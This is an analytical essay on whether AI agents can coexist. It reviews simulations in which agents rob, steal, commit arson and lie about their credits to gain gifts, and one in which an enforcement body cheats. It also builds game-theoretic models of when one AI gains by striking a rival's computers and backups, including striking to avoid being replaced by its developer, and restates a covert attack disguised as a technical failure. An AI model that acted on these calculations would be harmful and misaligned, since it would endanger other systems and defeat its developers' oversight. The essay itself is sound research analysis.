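The prompt described each agent as self-centred, "not restrained by any ethical considerations", and valuing glory above its own life. It also instructed the agent to stop resisting a robber only after losing to that robber many times. The progression from fighting to repeated defeat to submission was therefore largely set by the prompt. The experiment shows how this progression affects robbery, but it is weak evidence that agents would develop it without such instructions.

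### Is obedience coexistence?

Some of the drop in violence follows directly from the rules, because subordinates aren't allowed to resist their ruler. Victims fought back in about 80% of robberies before one agent ruled, and in about 27% afterwards. But robbery also fell, and the ruler seems to have been fairly restrained. Each of the nine agents acted once a day, so even a ruler that committed all the remaining robberies would have robbed on only one day in three.

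It's less clear that the ruler protected anyone. Under the instructions, superiors were to punish outsiders who robbed their subordinates, but agents had no action for punishing, so a superior could only rob the robber. Once everyone belonged to one group, there were no outsiders left to punish.

A subordinate can still farm and trade, so it keeps some agency. It needs about 2 units of land to grow, on average, the unit of food it eats each day, so 2 units is a natural minimum. But the ruler may take all of a subordinate's land, and Dai and colleagues counted actions rather than land holdings, so we can't tell from their results whether subordinates kept that much. Hobbes thought that subjects could resist a ruler who tried to kill them, but these subordinates couldn't resist at all.

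Even if every subordinate had kept enough land, the peace would not have been stable in the sense used here. An agent's rank depended partly on its land and food, so the ruler could always gain by taking more. The arrangement lasted because the subordinates had no way to end it in the simulation. Agents can coexist under this kind of obedience, but whether they do depends on the ruler.

### Five towns with the same constitution

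The AI company Emergence AI tried voting instead of a ruler. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and planned to run for 15 days in real time. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five towns had the same roles, starting resources and rules.

An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. The instructions and tool descriptions call assault, theft and arson crimes, but every agent has tools for committing all three.

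Each town starts with a constitution of five articles. The articles allow amendments, require agents to take part in public life, make equal standing depend on contribution, hold agents responsible for what they did under earlier identities, and reward verifiable work with credits. Agents can vote to change the constitution, add tools, create new agents or delete existing ones. A proposal passes if at least 70% of all agents support it.

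Beyond that, nothing enforced the rules. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, point out that an agent could report a crime at the police station, but that the report had no effect. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Voting and law-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 32 new articles |
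| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate voting, 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals, no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | Some proposals, no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most voting of all, 15 new articles |

(For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues' own breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, and neither account explains the difference.)

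Towns with more crime did not consistently lose more agents. The Gemini town had by far the most crimes and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected the actions they needed to survive. An agent in these towns can die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the Grok town's logs and concluded that its agents also seem to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. Theft may have contributed by leaving victims unable to recharge. Even so, the Grok town's record of 183 crimes and no survivors is much weaker evidence of agents destroying each other than it first appears.

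The laws don't seem to explain the peace in the Claude town either. Its agents passed 12 measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, but the town was already peaceful when they passed them. In the Grok town, fighting broke out within hours. The Gemini agents added 12 articles to their constitution while their crimes kept rising.

The Claude agents approved 98% of what they voted on, which Emergence AI describes as rubber-stamping. Their town also had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits while it still had some, usually claiming that it had none and was about to shut down. Such lies could be dangerous where agents keep each other alive with gifts, because they give agents a reason to ignore a genuine plea.

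A vote can also disable an agent permanently. Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion, and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The same procedure would also delete an agent that didn't consent, if enough of the others agreed.

### What the towns can show

Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the general pattern was the same, but it gives detailed figures for only one run per model. Ten copies of a model in the same town also influence each other constantly, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it three times with a newer Grok model and no enforcement. Survivors ranged from two to seven per run, and crimes from 0 to 33.

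To save money, the researchers also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. The towns show that the same rules can produce very different societies depending on the model. They can't establish a ranking of developers, and Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

The company concludes that peaceful agents pick up bad behaviour from their neighbours, which would matter a great deal for coexistence if true. Its main example is Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town. After an agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only crimes in 4,122 actions, whereas the Kade in the all-Claude town committed none in 1,826.

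That difference could easily be chance. At a rate of three crimes per 4,122 actions, an agent would commit no crimes in 1,826 actions about a quarter of the time. Kade's three crimes were also all part of one quarrel with an arsonist, so they look more like retaliation than the adoption of new norms.

The Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the restraining influence of more peaceful neighbours. They may be right, but a good part of the drop could come from giving the role of Anchor to a different model. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none of them played Anchor, whose role description includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggests physical confrontations. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' version of the town, where every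 agent ran on Grok, Anchor committed about 90% of the crimes in one set of runs.

### Refusing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their version to test the effects of enforcing the rules. They ran each of four arrangements five times. In the first, nothing happened to criminals. In the second and third, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the criminal received a penalty if the report was proven. Proof was uncertain in the second arrangement, but in the third a signed record of every action made it certain. In the fourth, the system blocked every attempt to use the crime tools.

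| Arrangement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment with uncertain proof | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment with certain proof | 251 | 9 |
| Refusal in advance | 0 | 0 |

In the ten runs with penalties, the nine ordinary agents committed less crime and Anchor committed more. The ordinary agents may have been responding more to the threat of punishment than to punishment itself. Those runs had only 28 proven reports, because agents had to walk to the police station to file one, but every agent's instructions included an explanation of how enforcement worked.

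A follow-up let agents report crimes from anywhere. They then reported about a third of all crimes, but the typical time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was still one simulated hour. Criminals also attacked the agents who had reported them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that punishment couldn't replace prevention, but judging by their own figures, the punishment was probably too weak to test this. By their estimate, a criminal gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was only about 69 points, even assuming every report was proven. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. A heavier penalty might not have stopped Anchor, though, because it treated a report as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

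In the last experiment, the ten agents now belonged to three organisations, one of which controlled the enforcement system that refused crimes and judged reports. While that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and it convicted innocent agents on all 55 false reports its agents filed. The victims kept complaining, but none proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. They were in much the same position as the subordinates in Dai and colleagues' simulation, who were safe only if their ruler chose to leave them alone.

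In the alternative arrangement, every organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if all the other organisations' copies accepted it. The same cheating then achieved nothing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows almost entirely from the design. They also have an interest in the result because they created the record system.

Because every other organisation must accept an action, the design also seems to let any one of them stop its rivals from acting by refusing everything they do. This didn't happen in the experiment because the cheating organisation still applied the rules honestly to the others' actions. Requiring acceptance from only a majority would remove the single veto, but a majority could then stop everyone else from acting.

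### Too little governance and too much

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, from April 2026, offers a mathematical account of how much governance a society needs. It gives each person and each AI system three variables: physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy. Each AI system also has a fourth, developmental freedom, which measures how far it has room to grow. The "coexistence objective" adds up safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and developmental freedom, and subtracts conflict. The whole society always moves in the direction that raises this objective fastest:

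dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here x is the list of all the variables, b is support from outside, and the cubic term limits growth. The matrix A contains everything that damps change, including governance, minus the ways in which people and AI systems reinforce each other. A sufficient condition for stability is that

λmin(damping) > δ × λmax(mutual reinforcement)

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the two matrices, and δ is a weight. In words, the damping must be stronger where it is weakest than the reinforcement is where it is strongest. The society then has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

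A simplified version with two parties shows how both too little and too much governance can fail. Each party gets 1 unit of outside support, gains 1 unit for every unit the other has, and loses q units for every unit of its own, where q rises with governance. Without the cubic term, the two parties are in balance when each has 1/(q − 1) units.

- If q is below 1, there is no stable balance. Each party's growth feeds the other's faster than damping can slow it.
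- If q is 2, each party settles at 1.
- If q is 5, each party settles at 0.25. This is perfectly stable, but neither has much.

If each party needs at least 0.5 to function, q has to be above 1 and no higher than 3. The paper proves that more governance always makes the stability condition easier to meet, so the harm from too much of it is a stable state in which nobody can do much. In the paper's simulations, too little or too much governance led to domination by one side, to both being stuck with little benefit, or to AI systems that couldn't develop.

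The model describes people living with AI. Its main network links people to AI systems, and AI systems can reinforce each other only through an optional extra term that affects their development. Governance restrains the AI systems from outside. Because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the variables describe, the stability condition would also hold for a group of only AI agents. So would the warning that a stable society can still leave its members below their floors.

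The model has everything moving towards a shared objective, which isn't true of agents with their own payoffs. In the 12-unit example, A disables B because doing so raises A's payoff, even though it lowers the total. That can't happen in the model, so the model can't show whether governance would stop an agent that wants to remove another. Stopping such an agent is the main reason to have governance among AI agents.

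### Designing institutions or trusting the agents

The strongest argument for designing institutions is that nobody controls all the agents. One organisation can choose a peaceful model and write careful instructions, but other agents may have a role like Anchor's. A system that blocks harmful actions works regardless of the agents' goals. Akkil and colleagues add that, according to theoretical work on language models, some prompt will still produce a behaviour that training has only made rarer. They recommend programs that check each action before it takes effect.

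Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite support the same conclusion. In one comparison of four mechanisms, contracts and mediators sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. In a simulated market with 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than fines or a court. But agents don't reliably choose such institutions. In another experiment, models trained to reason step by step often avoided joining a group that punished free-riders, and benefited from the others' contributions without contributing themselves.

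The main evidence for relying on dispositions is the Claude town, where ten agents had tools for violence and no enforcement but committed no crimes in 15 days. One of them, Anchor, had the same role description as in the Grok town, but it punched nobody and proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the crime in their town more to Anchor's role than to the rewards for crime. That seems right for Grok, but the same role led to no crime with Claude. The truces on Anthropic's server are further evidence that agents can make peace without an authority.

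Institutions also stop only what their designers thought of. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a limited amount of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching. Agents can also mislead each other or agree to act against a third using only permitted actions. Honest agents could easily refuse the four crime tools among their 39 because they didn't need them, but the coding agents on Anthropic's server couldn't do their jobs without the right to replace each other's work. Refusing every crime doesn't keep agents alive, either. In one of the first crime-free runs, seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy.

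How much to rely on each approach depends on whether the damage is reversible. If an action would permanently disable another agent, blocking it in advance is clearly better, because punishment comes too late for the victim and relying on agents' good dispositions fails if even one agent is hostile. For harms that nobody can list beforehand, the only option may be to use agents disposed to avoid causing them.

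Refusal also works only if the agents can't tamper with the system that refuses their actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' agents could only call the tools they had, so they couldn't attack the record or the program that checked it. Gallego's river-cleaning game had no such protection, so one program could make its rivals' time-outs endless.

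## Two very capable AIs and the temptation to strike first

If two AIs were more capable than any authority above them, no system could block their actions. Each might be able to delete the other's copies or seize the computers the other runs on, and each would know that the other could do the same. Nobody has observed a pair like this, so the arguments about what they would do come from essays, formal models and the study of wars between states.

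### When striking pays

Suppose two AIs each earn 10 per period, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. If they leave each other alone, each can expect a total of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 100. A successful strike removes the rival for good and gives the attacker both incomes, worth 200, while a failed strike leaves the attacker with nothing. Either way, the attempt reduces the attacker's total by 30. If a strike succeeds with probability p, the attacker can expect 200p − 30, which is more than 100 if p is above 0.65.

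These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the decision works. In this example, each AI cares only about its own income, knows its odds and has no third party to consider, and partial victories are impossible.

Now suppose that one AI thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will strike first and leave it with nothing. Peace is then worth only 60, so striking before the rival does is the better choice if p is above 0.45. Fear of being attacked has made the AI more willing to attack, even though its goal hasn't changed.

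The threat of retaliation, by contrast, discourages a first strike. If a struck rival can still inflict a loss of 80, perhaps through programs hidden on other machines, even a strike that is certain to succeed brings only 200 − 30 − 80 = 90. That is less than the 100 from peace, so striking is never the better choice.

| What the AI expects | Value of not striking | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
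| The rival stays peaceful | 100 | Above 0.65 |
| 40% chance that the rival strikes first | 60 | Above 0.45 |
| The rival stays peaceful, but would retaliate for 80 | 100 | Striking never pays |
| 40% chance that the rival strikes first, and it would retaliate for 80 | 60 | Above 0.85 |

The last row shows that retaliation deters an AI only if it believes it is fairly safe. If the AI puts its chance of being destroyed above 10%, peace is worth less than 90 to it, and a strike that is likely enough to succeed is again the better choice.

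Each AI's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Suppose a strike by either AI would succeed 60% of the time. If both feel safe, neither strikes. But each would strike if it saw more than a 10% risk of being destroyed, and each knows this about the other, so a false alarm could start a fight that neither wanted. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

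### Why a wasteful fight needs a cause

Even an AI with good odds could often do better by threatening to strike than by striking. Suppose A and B have 200 to divide in peace, and only A can strike. A strike has an 80% chance of giving A everything, B takes everything if it fails, and A loses 30 by fighting either way. A then expects 0.8 × 200 − 30 = 130 from striking, and B expects 0.2 × 200 = 40. Any deal that gives A between 130 and 160 is better for both, because they share the 30 that the fight would have wasted.

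This is the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed for states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives the example of two players who can split $100 if they agree, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. So wanting the same thing is not enough to make rational opponents fight. Fearon finds two main reasons why they might fight anyway.

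One reason bargaining can fail is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. If both players are sure of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Offering proof can also weaken the side that offers it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan had a much better idea than Russia of how well the Japanese army would do, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's defences would have the same problem, since the rival would repair any flaw it learned about.

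But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what it faced. Two AIs that could read each other's goals perfectly might discover a good reason to fight.

Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal they would both prefer. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who gets shot in the back can't retaliate.

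The two AIs are in the gunslingers' position if p is above 0.65 for both. With an 80% chance of success, each needs at least 130 to stay peaceful, but they have only 200 to share. At 65%, each needs exactly 100. Fearon's general condition is that no peaceful division can hold if attacking first, as opposed to being attacked, improves a side's odds by more than the two sides' costs added together. (Here each side's cost is 15% of the total. At p = 0.65, attacking first gives a 65% chance of winning instead of 35%, a difference of exactly 30 points.)

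Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks these advantages mostly do harm by narrowing the range of workable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle. He is also unconvinced that wars start from spirals of fear in which neither side would attack if it trusted the other, since two states should be able to resolve such fears by talking. The peace before 1914 is less reassuring when applied to new AIs, which would have no years of peace behind them.

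### When one side is about to get stronger

A shift in power can cause a war even if attacking first brings no advantage. Suppose that A and B are equally strong today, but an upgrade will raise A's chance of winning a fight to 90% next period. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 200 − 30 = 70. If it waits, A can give it at most the 20 that they earn together this period. From next period on, A could get 0.9 × 200 − 30 = 150 by fighting and won't settle for less. That leaves B at most 50, worth 45 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 65 to B, less than the 70 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

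A would promise B more, but would have no reason to keep the promise after the upgrade. If the upgrade raised A's chance only to 70%, B could get up to 101 and peace would be possible. A may therefore benefit from limiting its own growth, if it can convince B that it has done so.

B strikes to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to destroy it. Those terms would leave B with about 5 per period, half its present income, which might be plenty to keep going. Fearon stresses that declining powers in general fight for this reason. So an AI might destroy a rival that would have let it live.

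Powell shows that first-strike advantages cause wars in much the same way. A side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. In both cases, bargaining fails if the shift is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. He also describes a separate cause of war, the expense of staying armed. If each AI had to spend 3 of its 10 per period on guarding against the other, peace would be worth 70 instead of 100, and a strike would be better than peace above 0.5.

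### From war with humanity to war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. He expects the usual causes of war to be unusually strong in such a conflict. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought before, and humans may be too sure of winning to bargain. AIs may also improve in sudden jumps. Even the obvious compromises would shift power, since accepting an off switch would weaken an AI and being free to improve itself would strengthen it.

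Goldstein also worries that such a war would have no natural limits. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that holds back alone gets 0, while its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore best only if the other side does the same, so the two need an obvious limit that each can expect the other to respect. Human armies can spare each other's cities, but AIs may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return.

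Two AIs would have more in common with each other than with people. Both would run on chips in data centres and think at similar speeds, so some of Goldstein's reasons for misjudging an opponent wouldn't apply. Both would also have backups, so they could reach an obvious understanding that neither touches the other's. This would help them coexist, because an AI that has lost everything else can return if someone runs its backup. But AIs from different developers might understand each other no better than people understand them, and they too would have no history of conflict to learn from.

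Power shifts could be milder or more severe. If both AIs improve at the same pace, their odds against each other don't change, so waiting is safe. If progress comes in jumps and one AI improves first, the other is in B's position before the upgrade and may have only days to decide whether to strike.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe the conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that under today's law, which gives AIs no protection, each side's best move is to disempower the other permanently, even though the conflict would do both great harm. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can make many small exchanges that benefit both.

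Trade would also make peace more attractive in the numerical example, because a destroyed rival can't trade. If trade raised each AI's income from 10 to 14 per period, peace would be worth 140, and a strike would be better than peace only if its chance of success were above 0.85. At 17 per period, a strike would never be better. But two AIs may have less to offer each other than people and AIs do, since an AI that lacks a skill might learn it. Contracts also need a court to enforce them. Human courts could do this for two AIs, but not if both are strong enough to ignore the judgment.

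### The case for an early fight to the death

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, makes the most confident forecast of a first strike, calling war between AIs "a near certainty". In this account, the attacker secretly maps its rival's computers and backups, destroys them all at once and disguises the result as a technical failure. The essayist argues that even if most AIs preferred to cooperate, a single one built to hunt the others would force the rest to attack first.

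Parts of this argument conflict. The essay treats attacking as always the safest choice, but in the numerical example an AI with poor odds does worse by striking, even if it is afraid. The essay also suggests that the attacker might wait until it can reach every copy of its rival, but the rival could then delay the attack for a long time by keeping one copy out of reach. A. Nobody replies that the loser would spend its remaining existence in hiding while the winner grew stronger. That is plausible, but it is no longer a single decisive blow. The forecast is also hard to test because its first sign would be advanced AI systems failing for no apparent reason, and software often fails that way already.

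Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, work out how fast an attack by one AI on another would need to be. The first AI's attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the first AI's lead over the second plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. With an average lead of 60 days, 6 days to prepare the attack and 3 to prepare the defence, the attack is almost certain to succeed. With a lead of 15 days and an attack that takes 30 days to prepare, the chance of success is about 0.3%.

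They tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, at least at first. When both sides have invested little in finding security flaws, the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all the flaws.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. In the example with 100 and 200, a failed strike was fatal, and striking was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 0.65. If the attacker could go back to earning 10 per period after failing, that threshold would fall to 0.3.

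An AI with little to lose might accept even worse odds. If its developer is about to replace it with a new version, peace is worth only the 10 it gets before then. If a strike would also save it from replacement, striking is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 0.2. The language models in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, which always went to war when the last round was known in advance, may have reasoned similarly. But most strikes at such odds would fail, so desperate AIs might fail visibly several times before one succeeded.

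### Deterrence by sabotage

Retaliation deters an attack by punishing it afterwards, whereas a prominent proposal from 2025 relies on stopping a rival before it becomes too strong. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical strikes on data centres. The paper recommends that states reduce the risk of a wider war by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

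In the bargaining model's terms, the threat is meant to prevent a power shift. It can do so only if rivals notice the shift in time and can delay the project long enough to matter. Critics doubt both conditions, because an AI project may give few outward signs of how close it is to a breakthrough, and its developers can spread the work over many sites or keep copies of the models they have trained. If AI systems rapidly improve themselves, the chance to sabotage the project could pass before another state decides to act.

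The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage would itself be a first strike against a system that hasn't yet harmed anyone. A state that wrongly believed its rival was close could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent. Defenders of the proposal can answer that states have these motives whether or not anyone names them, and that clear warnings are safer than unspoken ones.

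The actors in this proposal are states. A state whose AI project is sabotaged still has an army and a government, so it can keep bargaining, but the same sabotage might destroy an AI. This kind of deterrence could therefore keep the peace between states by disabling AIs, which would not help the AIs coexist. Two AIs might use a milder version, in which each threatens to disrupt the other's next upgrade but not its current version. That would limit shifts in power without disabling either AI, provided that each could tell an attack on its upgrade from an attack on itself.

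### Merging into one agent

Two AIs could also end the danger by merging. Each would hand its resources to a new agent whose goal is a compromise between theirs, weighted by how well each would have done in a fight. Merging would avoid the waste of a fight, and because only one agent would remain, neither side could break the deal later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that superintelligent AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, perhaps well enough to act as a single agent in dealing with humanity.

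The AIs would have to be careful about how they combine their goals. In the 12-unit example, a merged agent that maximized the sum of the two values would spend all the computing time on A's goal, because A values each unit more than B does. B should agree to merge only if the merged agent guarantees B's goal a share of the computing time, or maximizes the product of the two gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does.

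Even a merger that serves both goals well replaces two agents with one. Both original AIs give up their agency, though they do so voluntarily and may get most of what they wanted. They might not mind, since an AI that cares only about proving theorems has no reason to insist on proving them itself. But it is hard to call this coexistence, since neither original AI continues as an agent.

The AIs could keep the option to leave the merger, so that either could take back its resources and act alone. That would preserve some agency, but an AI that left could then attack, so the merger is a credible promise not to attack only to the extent that nobody can undo it.

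They might instead build a third agent whose only job is to enforce their agreement, like the sheriff the gunslingers lacked. Both AIs could then keep their own goals and go on acting. They would depend on the enforcer much as the subordinates in Dai and colleagues' study depended on their ruler, so they would have to make it strong enough to stop either of them but unable to take over.

### Could they check each other's promises?

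Both a merger and an ordinary truce would be easier if AIs could verify each other's claims. Programs have an advantage over people here, because one program can read another's code. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

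Real AIs would find this much harder. The behaviour of a neural network depends on billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't directly reveal what the network will do in a new situation. A stronger AI might be able to work it out, but by then its rival might be equally good at hiding things. An AI could also show its rival one program while running another elsewhere, and even a perfect inspection of the first would miss the second. Even an honest AI has a reason to refuse inspection, since a rival that can read its code can look for weaknesses in it. Promises an AI makes now may also not bind later versions of it.

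Some of these problems would be smaller if the two AIs built a new system together. Both could inspect it from the start, and neither would have to reveal its own workings. Each would still need to be sure that the other had handed over its resources without secretly keeping some.

Handing over resources in small steps might help. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states never fight. A jump in power can lead to war, but the jump has to be fairly large if fighting destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. With 15% destroyed, one side's chance of winning would have to jump by at least 18 percentage points to make fighting certain. Two AIs could try to keep the shift in power from each step well below that. Small steps reduce the need for trust, but the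 AIs would still need verification, because the model assumes that both sides can see every step.

### Staying separate

If an attack is too slow or too risky and a merger is too hard to verify, the two AIs may coexist. This seems most likely if they reach similar abilities at about the same time. The leader then has little time to turn its advantage into a successful attack, and training a stronger version may take longer than the lead lasts. An early fight is most likely when one AI has a long lead and can attack quickly.

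Defences that require few resources would make it more likely that several AIs continue to coexist. In the numerical example, an AI could only strike or wait. Suppose it can also give up 20 in value to build a defence that would make any strike against it fail. Peace behind this defence is worth 80, more than the 60 it can expect from waiting unprotected with a 40% risk of attack. Striking is now the better choice only if its chance of success is above 55%, rather than 45%. An AI with a 50% chance of success that fears an attack would therefore do better to defend itself than to strike.

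Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about AIs that don't know which of them is ahead. They argue that such an AI finds defence more attractive because it is less confident that its own attack would succeed and more worried about being attacked. This suggests that some secrecy could be good for peace. That seems to conflict with Fearon's warning about private information, but the warning applies to an AI that overrates its strength and so demands too much, whereas an AI that is unsure of its strength is cautious.

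A peace that holds for now may not last. If the risk of a fight is 1% in every period, the chance of 100 periods without one is about 37%. For the AIs to keep coexisting, the risk has to keep falling, for example because backups spread to more places or because other AIs become strong enough to punish an attacker.

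## Coalitions that expel their own members

A third AI could help to punish an attacker, but it could also join the attack. With three or more agents, any of them can be outnumbered, and an agent that helps to remove another may be removed next. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, modelled this problem for societies where promises cannot be enforced. They asked which groups hold together when any sufficiently strong part can expel the rest.

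### When a group can trust itself

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members'. A randomly chosen member proposes a smaller group that would keep control. Its members vote, and everyone left out counts as voting no. If the yes votes carry enough power, the group permanently eliminates everyone else, and the process repeats among the survivors. It ends when the remaining members keep their group as it is. They then share the resources, for example in proportion to power, so each member wants to hold as large a share of the final group's power as possible. Everyone can foresee how the later rounds will go.

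A subgroup is *winning* if it has more than a required share of the whole group's power. Under majority rule, that share is half. A group is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller group that is both winning and self-enforcing. This definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because whether a group qualifies depends only on smaller groups. It can be worked out from the bottom up, calling each agent by its power:

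- A single agent is self-enforcing, since there is nobody to remove it.
- Two agents of unequal power are not. The stronger has more than half of their combined power and removes the weaker.
- Agents 3, 4 and 5 are self-enforcing. None of them has more than half of the total of 12. Any two do, but no pair would last. If Agents 3 and 4 removed Agent 5, Agent 4 would then remove Agent 3, so Agent 3 refuses to take part. In the other two pairs, the weaker partner refuses for the same reason.

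The three agents are safe because no two of them can trust each other. More generally, a group is stable if every subgroup strong enough to take over would itself be unstable, which Acemoglu and colleagues regard as their key insight.

Adding Agent 6 brings the total power to 18, so a coalition needs more than 9 to win. Agents 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and can trust each other as a trio, so they expel Agent 6. The other three trios would also be winning and self-enforcing, but the trio with the least power prevails because its members get larger shares. Agent 3 would get 3/12 of the resources with Agents 4 and 5, but only 3/13 with Agents 4 and 6.

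If the newcomer has a power of 13 instead, the total is 25, and the newcomer has more than half of it alone. It removes everyone else. Other values give other results:

| Power of the newcomer | Who remains | Who is expelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5, 3 and 4 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 6 |
| 13 | 13 | 3, 4 and 5 |

A newcomer with power 4.5 is therefore safe, one with 6 is expelled, and one with 13 has sole control. In this model, an agent that gains power can be expelled, unless it gains enough to rule alone. *Too Big to Prevail* reports a similar experimental result. When the members of a coalition could renegotiate the split after joining, being too strong could hurt a player, presumably because others expected a strong player to demand more.

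Requiring more than a simple majority for expulsion can backfire as a remedy. It protects the members of small groups from one another, which makes it safer for them to combine against someone else. Suppose removing anyone takes more than 58% of the power. Agent 4 has only 57% of the power in a pair with Agent 3, so it can no longer betray Agent 3. But the pair has 58.3% of the power of all three, which is enough to expel Agent 5. For these three agents, any requirement from about 56% up to just under 75% leads two of them to expel the third. At 75% or above, all three are safe again.

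### Why groups of 3, 7 and 15 last

Under majority rule, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on are self-enforcing when agents have nearly equal power, meaning that a larger group always has more power than a smaller one.

If groups of k agents are self-enforcing, the next larger size that lasts is 2k + 1. In any group of between k + 1 and 2k agents, some k of them have more than half the power and can safely expel the others. (With exactly 2k agents, it's the stronger half.) In a group of 2k + 1, however, any k agents have less than half the power, and every larger subgroup would itself break up. Starting from 1, this gives 3, then 7, then 15.

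A group of any other size shrinks to the next smaller size that lasts. Ten agents become seven, and the three strongest are expelled because the winning group with the least total power prevails. The pattern changes when agents have exactly equal power, because two equal agents can't remove each other. They can therefore trust each other, and two out of three equal agents can safely expel the third.

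The pattern also requires power to be more nearly equal as groups grow. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, it holds if the members' deviations from some common level of power add up to less than that level. This allows an average deviation of up to about 14% for seven agents, but less than 7% for fifteen. If power is very unequal, a self-enforcing group can have any number of members except two.

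These groups tolerate small changes in power, but under majority rule, adding or losing even one member always stops them from being self-enforcing. If one of fifteen nearly equal agents crashes, seven of the remaining fourteen expel the other seven, leaving eight disabled in total. Coexistence in such a group is therefore stable only if no member is ever lost by chance.

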